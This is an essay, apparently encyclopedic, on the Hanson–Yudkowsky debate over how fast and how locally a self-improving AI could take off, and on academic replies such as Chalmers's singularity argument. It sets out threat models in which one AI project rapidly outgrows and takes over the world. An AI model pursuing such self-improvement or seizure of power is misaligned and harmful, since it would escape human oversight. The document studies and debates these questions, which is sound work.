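# How academics took up the Hanson–Yudkowsky Foom debate, 2010 to 2015

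## The 2008 debate and where scholars stood before 2010

The Hanson–Yudkowsky Foom debate was an exchange of blog posts about how quickly an artificial intelligence could improve itself, and whether this could let a single project take over the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, conducted most of it on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. They debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, republished the posts as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

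Between 2010 and 2015, philosophers and computer scientists wrote about the subject of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate in journals, technical reports and books. To see what they took from the debate and what they left out, a reader needs to know the earlier argument that both the bloggers and the academics drew on, the two positions in 2008, and what AI researchers thought at the time.

### Good's argument

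The inherited argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs in four steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
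4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, lists forerunners of the idea, including a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and a 1959 version by Good himself.

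Most of the later dispute concerns the fourth step. A machine able to design a better machine might take a week to do it, or thirty years. Each improvement might be large or small, and might be harder to find than the last. Good's paragraph also leaves out what everyone else is doing in the meantime and whether rival machines are close behind the first.

The debate combined the questions of whether there will be an intelligence explosion, how fast it would be, and how local it would be. The last two concern the "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. In a local takeoff, one small project outgrows the rest of the world, rather than the whole economy growing together as many firms and countries share the new technology. "Foom", an onomatopoeic word that Der Spiegel (2026) traces to 2008, was the debaters' name for a takeoff that is both very fast and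 local. Answering one question does not settle the others, since an explosion could take a century, and a very fast one could still advance thousands of competing firms at about the same pace.

### Yudkowsky's case for foom

Hanson opened the main part of the exchange with "AI Go Foom" (November 2008), in which he summarized Yudkowsky's argument. According to that argument, a machine can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, while people change themselves mainly by thinking new thoughts. A mind working to improve itself grows faster as it gets smarter, and a faster-growing mind eventually overtakes a slower-growing one, however far behind it starts. If the advantage is big enough, one computer might go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days.

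Yudkowsky replied that his thesis was different. He had sketched it that June in "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", using the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection is one, since it finds the rare arrangements of matter that copy themselves well, and human engineering is another. In both, Yudkowsky separated the object level (the things the process designs) from the meta level (the process doing the designing). Cats, for example, do not redesign the natural selection that produced them. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains have the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Only rarely has a product changed the process that made it. Yudkowsky's examples were sex in biology, and writing and science in human history. He wrote that everything went faster after each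 one.

An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would end this division, because every gain in design skill would improve the designer. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, distance grows linearly: dx/dt = c, so x = ct. If speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, then dx/dt = kx, and distance grows exponentially. He described self-improving AI as roughly the same change applied to the history of optimization, "folding that graph in on itself". He thought the result would be one of two curves. Below some threshold, the AI is too weak to improve itself much and the curve stays flat; above it, the curve rises explosively, or goes "foom".

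The obvious objection is that improvements may get harder to find as fast as the AI gets better at finding them. Yudkowsky answered with evidence from human evolution. Under roughly constant selection pressure, evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further step towards the human brain. That evidence covers only progress up to human intelligence, and he had less to support continued progress beyond it. He argued that there is nothing special about the human level and that human thinking has many visible flaws that a redesign could remove. Hanson did not accept this, and pointed out in the comments on "What Core Argument?" (December 2008) that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

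Yudkowsky conceded that his comparisons were analogies, which could support qualitative predictions at best. He was willing to say that things should speed up a lot, but not to derive a doubling time.

### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson offered doubling times. He distrusted forecasts that imagine the details of one unprecedented case, because errors accumulate as details are added. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post, he looked instead at the statistics of past events that seemed similar, which were the few occasions when growth had suddenly accelerated.

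Hanson published the numbers that same month in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum. For foragers he measured growth by population, which rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years. For the later eras he used farming population and world output. In later writing he gave rounder figures, with a much shorter doubling time for foragers.

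| Era | Doubling time, 2008 article | Doubling time, later writing | Speed-up over previous era, 2008 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | about 100,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 1,000 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

Each switch took much less time than one doubling under the old regime. Each era also lasted for a similar number of doublings (nine for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry), so Hanson thought another jump might be due within a century or so. If it resembled the last two, he wrote, the world economy would double every week to month. His own ratios imply slower growth, since fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks and divided by 60 is about three months. His later wording, "every few months or less", fits the arithmetic better. At any of these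 rates, the economy would grow more in a year or two than it has since the Industrial Revolution.

Hanson argued that only something that touched nearly everything could cause such a jump, and that the one input nearly everything needs is human labour, which earns about two-thirds of income in rich countries. His favoured candidate was whole brain emulation. Engineers would scan a particular human brain finely enough to record every neuron and its connections, model how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the whole as a program that behaves as the original brain would. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands. Factories could then make workers, at a cost that fell as fast as the cost of computing. This forecast requires only that machines be as able as people and cheap to copy, not that they grow ever more intelligent.

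In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky attacked Hanson's method, arguing that a trend is only as reliable as whatever produces it. Human engineers produced Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, so no one should extend it past the point where minds a million times faster do the engineering. He applied the same argument to series of economic growth rates. Hanson replied in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism" that history mostly does not support Yudkowsky's rival account, in which changes to the optimizing process drive the great accelerations. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops. Scientific thinking had appeared in many earlier times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

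Neither man had much data. Hanson based his forecast for the size of the next jump on two earlier ratios, and he gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. But he was not a gradualist. He expected output to double in weeks or months, so little of the dispute was about speed in the ordinary sense.

### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about locality. In "Setting the Stage" (November 2008), Hanson wrote that they both expected machine intelligence to bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, thought it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and agreed that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over whether emulations or hand-coded AI would come first. Their largest disagreement, he thought, was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would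 go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson again argued first from history. Those who start a new mode of growth gain on everyone else, but their gain seems to have shrunk with each new mode. Early humans displaced their rivals. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe, which gained as a bloc on outsiders. *Outside View of Singularity* gives three reasons for the trend. Fewer generations now pass within one doubling, so a head start has less time to compound. People have become better at sharing information, so an insight can spread without its owners replacing everyone else. Economies also depend on one another, so one can less easily displace the others. Hanson thought the last two trends were likely to continue.

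Hanson also imagined a company called UberTool that would secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it could enter and dominate most industries. Investors would want to know why they should believe this was possible. The nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help build better computer tools, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Despite this strong start, the team lost most of its funding and dispersed, and its tools never made it radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued in "Friendly Teams" that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains, so its progress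 did not improve the intelligence designing the tools.

They also disagreed about what an AI mostly consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, and that architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights, which a small team might find first. He also doubted that AI projects could trade what their systems had learned. Two AIs might each have a concept of an apple but represent it so differently that learning it again would be easier than translating it. In "Shared AI Wins" Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on standards, after which everyone's improvements accumulate. He argued that a mind needs a vast store of content as well as a good design, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. One project could pull away if an AI's ability came mostly from a few insights that were hard to copy,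 but probably not if it came from many small improvements that leaked out or could be sold and combined. Neither side had an AI of the relevant kind to examine, and both argued from the state of the field in 2008.

By December, Hanson thought there was little substance to the central argument. In "What Core Argument?" he took the claim to be that one AI could grow from unimportance to world domination in roughly a week. He estimated this growth at over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, which is about one doubling every three hours. He wrote that many things in any economy feed one another's growth, but other factors mute the feedback, so the result is usually steady exponential growth.

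Yudkowsky rejected the one-week timescale. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to its critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had advanced nanotechnology, then more. In "What I Think, If Not Why" he added that his argument would hold equally well if the foom took two years. Hanson remarked that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that they were "still talking about a local foom", and that projects had kept secrets for two years before. He could accept a foom a hundred times slower far more easily than one that was not local.

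### What AI researchers thought

In 2008, the same year as the debate, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. According to AAAI's page on the panel, its task was to sort the "myths and potential realities" of public anxiety about the subject, and its members included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Barbara Grosz. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Its chairs published an interim report that August (Horvitz and Selman 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*).

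One of the panel's three subgroups studied the pace and control of AI and reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman recorded "overall skepticism" about that prospect, a "coming singularity", and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup wanted researchers to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to turn attention to nearer-term problems. The other two subgroups considered such problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI, and liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems.

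The report is good evidence of what prominent AI researchers believed in 2009, but it contains little argument for those beliefs. Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities and no count of dissenters, and they mentioned the rationale for the scientists' comfort without explaining it. The closest they came was a remark that AI scientists themselves found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing, which bears on when human-level AI might arrive but hardly on what would follow. They named the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov, but neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky. The scepticism was about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Horvitz and Selman did not raise speed and locality as separate questions, though some panelists recommended work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms.

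In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as too alarmist. The philosopher David Chalmers, also an outsider to the field, complained in 2010 that academics had neglected the subject, and he set out to state Good's argument with the care it had lacked.

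## Chalmers's argument and the replies to it, 2010 to 2012

Chalmers began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He recalled in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that he first met the word "singularity" in 1997 on Yudkowsky's website. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, a conference run by Yudkowsky's employer, then called the Singularity Institute, prompted him to write about the subject. In the long article that followed, *The Singularity* (2010, Journal of Consciousness Studies), Chalmers said that others had already discussed his main themes, mostly outside universities. He wanted to write the argument out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise was false.

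Chalmers's bibliography lists three works by Hanson and four by Yudkowsky, including a 2009 post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, but nothing from their 2008 exchange. Chalmers cited Hanson's growth-era article only in a footnote, as an exception to academic neglect of the subject, and did not discuss the growth eras. He drew on Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk for the proposal that engineers should prove an AI's values are benign before building it. He took more from a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky described a "speed explosion". If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AIs running on the faster computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole series fits within four years. Chalmers distinguished this from the intelligence explosion because a machine that thinks the same thoughts faster is not more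 intelligent in his sense.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defined three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
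3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, choosing long periods so that the premises would be easier to accept. He himself thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, though he would be surprised if it came within three decades. He thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the step from AI+ to AI++, and noted that some people would say days. His conclusion holds whether a takeoff lasts thirty years or a weekend, so both sides of the 2008 debate could accept it.

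Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban, or a loss of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivially true. If machines cannot design better machines, for example, that is not a defeater, and the argument fails.

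Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution seem extendible. Chalmers argued that AI would come either from one of these or from a method, such as emulation, that would help people find an extendible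 one.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh later objected to this step. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Walsh used Chalmers's remark about improving a learning algorithm as an example of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. The objection only slightly weakens the second premise, because human engineers may do the improving there, as they do with other software. It matters more for the third premise, where the machines must do it.

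### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supported the third premise by turning Good's paragraph into a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can create another at least δ more intelligent than itself, the series will eventually pass any given level, including AI++. The logic is sound, but each system might not be able to do this. The argument assumes that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

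Suppose people build an AI 10% more intelligent than themselves. Under the thesis, it is also at least 10% better at designing AIs. People could build an AI at 1.1 times the human level, so this AI can build one at 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the human level. After n generations the level is 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 when n exceeds ln 100 / ln 1.1, or about 48.3. A hundredfold gain, which Chalmers offered as one possible mark of superintelligence, therefore takes 49 generations.

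He also described how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total would level off near 1.21 times its starting level. The last column below adds an intermediate case, in which the gain in generation n is 10% divided by n.

| Generations | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time | Gain is 10%/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
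| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

The intermediate case has no ceiling, because gains that shrink with every generation can still add up without limit if they do not shrink too quickly, as Ord (2026) showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But this growth can be too slow to produce superintelligence soon. If generation n brings a gain of 10%/n, a hundredfold gain would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. Chalmers's argument therefore needs gains that hold up reasonably well over the first few dozen generations.

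The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at a month each, but about five centuries at ten years each. To support "soon after", Chalmers added the assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain. In his most extreme example, each machine takes two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. He accepted that physics rules this out. Ord treats the time per generation as the deciding quantity, and shows that capability can go to infinity by a finite date only if that time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

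Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within AI itself, and he gave three answers. First, a 10% gain in the relevant abilities might well bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. He considered the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average human relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and an average human would design nothing of importance. Second, designers need not rely on small improvements, since they can foresee a promising kind of system quite unlike the current one and build it directly. Third, if intelligence did level off, a modest gain in it combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. The third answer seems the safest, but it partly replaces the intelligence explosion with a speed explosion.

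Chalmers's argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If intelligence grows by a constant percentage on one scale, it grows by a constant amount on the logarithm of that scale. Chalmers conceded that for any measure on which his argument works, there will almost certainly be a rescaled one on which it fails, so he restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence.

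Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that doesn't require a single measure of intelligence. It assumes a capacity G, such as programming ability, in which any gain brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create systems with G. It also assumes that a capacity we care about, H, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, rises when G rises far enough. Then, if people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode and H will rise with it. This version doesn't depend on "intelligence" naming one thing, but it still needs the proportionality thesis, now applied to G, and it raises the further question of how closely G and H are connected. Chalmers acknowledged that programming ability might explode without much effect on the ability to make peace.

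Chalmers concluded that motivation was the most likely obstacle to an explosion. People might choose not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might choose not to build successors. He came closest to the dispute over local takeoff when he considered how a believer in the singularity might reply, which was that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater systems would be enough. Chalmers thought this might well be right if that system were the first AI+. If other AI+ systems already existed, they might control it and block the path to AI++. He said the answer depended on motives and capacities that are hard to predict. He did not take up Hanson and Yudkowsky's argument about how big a lead the first system would gain and why.

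### The symposium

The Journal of Consciousness Studies published 26 invited commentaries on Chalmers's argument. In his reply, Chalmers estimated that four firmly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were firmly against. He did not classify the philosopher Richard Brown's article, which was about consciousness. The commentators, who included nine philosophers and eight AI researchers, were much more favourable as a group than the AAAI panel of 2009. But they were invited, and several already worked on the subject, so the count is a poor guide to academic opinion. Only three of the firm sceptics engaged with Chalmers's premises in detail.

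One of the three was Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale. He objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series converges to a limit, as in the third column of the table. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this case, because each system in the series must exceed the last by at least δ. That is logically correct, but it does not show that such a series will exist. McDermott's objection is then a reason to doubt that each AI can create a successor δ better than itself, and Chalmers agreed that someone could question this. He added that hundreds of very fast AI+ systems would come close to AI++ anyway, and might do in a second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years. Walsh (2016) later repeated the point about convergence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, noting that a system can improve itself infinitely often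 and still never double its intelligence.

A teacher in a Berkeley audience had given Chalmers a more vivid version of the problem. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better at teaching than anyone alive. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers thought the parody worth studying. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the pupils' brains would probably bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing AI is different.

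Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a problem for the first premise. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve must live on one of those planets, so our own existence tells us little about whether the process is easy to repeat. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to one possible reply, the self-indication assumption, under which we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. He also agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses is some evidence that it is not so rare. Still, he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. He had doubted that emulation was an extendible method, and he did not mention that relying on it makes his second premise depend more heavily on emulations helping people to find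 another route.

Other commentators questioned what exactly would grow in an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, one of the four firm supporters, devoted part of *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) to the difference between speed and intelligence. He wrote that if everything in a virtual world sped up equally, its inhabitants might notice nothing. Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw, and suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which counts as "intelligence". The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

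The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already and we are simulations run by superintelligent beings, who will probably destroy us before we become a threat. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run most of their simulations without watching them and collect statistics at the end, and would have little to fear from them. He added that his conclusion already allowed for defeaters, and that such a catastrophe would be one.

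Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Human capacities have grown enormously, IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and growth has sped up before. If these trends continue, he argued, our descendants will be superintelligent within a few centuries without any special argument about machines designing machines. Chalmers answered that three points a decade makes 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ at best, and that Hanson had given no argument for the enormous speed-up he needed. That was a little unfair, since Hanson had repeated his growth-era argument for such a speed-up. But that argument is about the total capacity of a civilisation, whereas Chalmers had defined AI++ by comparing individual minds.

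Hanson also thought that the conflicts Chalmers feared between people and machines were ordinary conflicts between generations, in which the old want the young to treat them well and keep their values. He proposed handling them in the ordinary way, through contracts by which older generations save for retirement and pay younger ones to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers objected that humans might have too little to offer AI+ systems, and that those systems might have no reason to respect human law, just as invading societies have often had little respect for the laws of the people they found. He concluded that the machines' values would matter even under Hanson's plan. Hanson's commentary was written for an academic audience, but it did not mention his earlier dispute with Yudkowsky or discuss locality, the question of whether one project might leave the rest behind.

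In his article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would stop anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubted that this would work because a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal intelligence, so by the time the nanny reached a given level of intelligence, a rival would be one level higher. He also worried that a single breakaway project could ruin the plan. The first objection assumes that competing projects stay fairly close together, which is nearer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's, but Chalmers did not defend that assumption.

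Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of the 26 articles focused on the proportionality thesis or on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on these two issues.

### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad examined the thesis closely in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which appeared online in 2024. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he attacked the assumption that rapid growth would then continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

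Much of Thorstad's case is that ideas are becoming harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and for fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, because the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad attributes this to the problems getting harder rather than to the researchers, so replacing people with AIs would not remove the difficulty. Bottlenecks would slow progress further. If nine-tenths of a process can go arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot speed up, the whole becomes only ten times faster. He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it, citing chess and Go, where exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in ratings. This last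 piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because it runs into Chalmers's difficulty about rescaled measures. The ratings are already on a logarithmic scale, on which each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten.

Thorstad then turned to the Turing example, which he took to be Chalmers's whole argument for the thesis. He objected that a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, cannot show that returns will not diminish later. He also argued that Chalmers had confused intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Finally, the computer Turing designed could not design anything, so the example does not contain one full turn of the cycle.

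These objections to the example seem right. Chalmers said the thesis needs to hold only for some class of systems and for a limited number of generations, but 49 generations is a long way to extrapolate from Turing. The wider case for scepticism is less decisive. Thorstad claims only that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof, not that an explosion is impossible. Falling research productivity also does not by itself imply slower progress, because progress depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows as well.

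Ord sets out a model from growth economics that makes this exact. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where k is a constant, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β (above 0) allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if AIs do the research on a fixed stock of computers, more efficient software means more researchers, so L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

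dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, even though each idea is harder to find than the last, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. By Thorstad's figures for chips, the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold over four decades, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 33-million-fold over five decades. A workforce that grew in step with the number of transistors would have had labour to spare, although it would still have had to wait for factories and energy.

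Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, with no increase in each worker's intelligence, and that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. The model does not support the proportionality thesis, but it suggests that rapid progress could happen even if the thesis is false.

Defenders of the singularity have since moderated their strongest claims somewhat. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author answer recent philosophical critics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend, and they support the strong one with evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the philosophers, treats the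 most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

When the co-author announced *Rebooting the Singularity* on an online forum, a reader questioned whether doubling the computing power amounts to doubling the number of researchers, since copies of one AI all have the same ideas. The co-author replied that copies of one excellent engineer could retrain and think of new things, whereas a company hiring more people has to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed about the first few copies, but expected a firm staffed entirely by copies of one person to share all of that person's blind spots. In Ord's equation, this dispute is about λ. If the reader is right, λ is low for copies of a single mind, and even a modest β could keep growth below exponential.

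## Muehlhauser and Salamon's review and Yudkowsky's report, 2012 to 2013

In 2012 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of academic essays edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. The editors distinguished two scenarios called a "singularity". In one, software improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. In the other, people enhance their minds and bodies until they become something other than human. The book also contains short responses to some of the chapters, including one by Hanson to a chapter by two of Yudkowsky's colleagues.

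### Muehlhauser and Salamon's three claims

In their chapter *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute review the evidence for three claims. The first is that people have a substantial chance of creating human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, an intelligence explosion has a good chance of then producing vastly superhuman AI. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could do enormous good.

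For the first claim, Muehlhauser and Salamon started with a simple model in which a coin toss decides each year whether AI arrives, and nobody knows how the coin is weighted. By 2012 the coin had come up "no AI" for 56 years, counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. A run that long would happen only about 0.3% of the time if the chance of AI were 10% a year, but about 57% of the time if it were 1% a year.

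The run of years without AI is therefore evidence against a high yearly chance, but it barely helps in choosing between low ones. A yearly chance of one in a million fits the run even better than 1% does, yet 1% implies about a 59% chance of AI between 2012 and 2100, while one in a million implies less than 0.01%. Support for a "substantial chance" has to come from other evidence, such as trends in hardware and algorithms, which is harder to put into numbers.

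The second claim relies on the advantages of digital minds, which can run on more hardware than fits in a skull, send signals far faster than nerves do, copy themselves, and edit their own code. These advantages are good reasons to expect machines to surpass people. They are weaker evidence that each improvement would make the next one easier, and no evidence that one project would pull ahead, since every project could use them.

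Muehlhauser and Salamon also pointed out that the tasks left to humans are a bottleneck, so automating 99% of AI design instead of 98% matters more than automating 51% instead of 50%. If machines do their share instantly and people do the rest at the usual pace, going from 50% to 51% raises the speed of the whole process from 2 to 2.04 times the original, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100 times. Progress could look gradual for years and then speed up abruptly as the last human tasks were automated, but a single task that was hard to automate could also keep the whole process slow.

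Muehlhauser and Salamon noted significant debate over how "fast or local" the takeoff would be, cited the 2008 exchange, and said they would not discuss the matter. Their third claim does not depend on the answer, because many competing AIs that cared nothing for people might be as dangerous as one. But the answer matters a great deal for the remedy, since it affects how many projects someone would have to make safe.

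### Hanson's printed comment

Hanson did not raise locality either. His response, which the forum post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reprints in full, develops his earlier point against Chalmers about conflict between generations. He argued that Muehlhauser and Salamon's worry had little to do with machines. In his view, human capacity grows ever faster, and values change faster when capacity does, so people increasingly live to see younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. To make the point, he quoted Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning about AI with "descendants" in place of "machines".

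Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down until someone could build an AI with stable, desirable goals. Hanson compared this to political totalitarianism, in which rulers sacrifice economic growth to keep control. "Value totalitarians", he wrote, would sacrifice growth in capacity until they could be sure of controlling their descendants' values. He doubted this was feasible. Either every team would have to adopt good values, or the first successful team would have to do so and then stop all the others. The second option is close to a local takeoff. Hanson objected to the concentration of power it would need but did not discuss how likely it was. He still conceded that value totalitarianism deserved consideration.

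The person who reposted the comment, while stressing that Muehlhauser and Salamon might answer differently, replied that calling something a descendant does not make it one. Someone could call a computer virus our child without having any reason to treat it like one. An AI's designers must also give it some values, so choosing harmful ones, or leaving the choice to chance, respects its freedom no more than choosing good ones. This reply works well against the charge of brainwashing but does not address Hanson's worry about who would have the power to stop the other teams.

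In the same volume, Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* argued that an explosion would very likely follow once someone built an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, and rejected a series of proposed limits on its speed. Their critic, the futurist Peter Bishop, questioned the premise that such an AI would understand its own design. He argued that people do not understand their own, and that they might build a neural network that neither they nor the network itself could explain. Bishop also thought that AIs would probably work in teams, as their makers would, and complained that Loosemore and Goertzel never defined how fast an "explosion" had to be.

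### The 2011 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky had meanwhile kept arguing about locality. In June 2011 they debated before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions.

Much of the argument was again about whether a mind's power comes mostly from its design or, as Hanson thought, from how much it knows. Yudkowsky now guessed that about ten deep insights were still missing, and probably not a hundred. He imagined a small team finding the last of them and building "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson compared a mind to New York, whose layout has many faults. He argued that a better-planned city in the desert would still attract few people, because a city's value comes mostly from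 what is already there.

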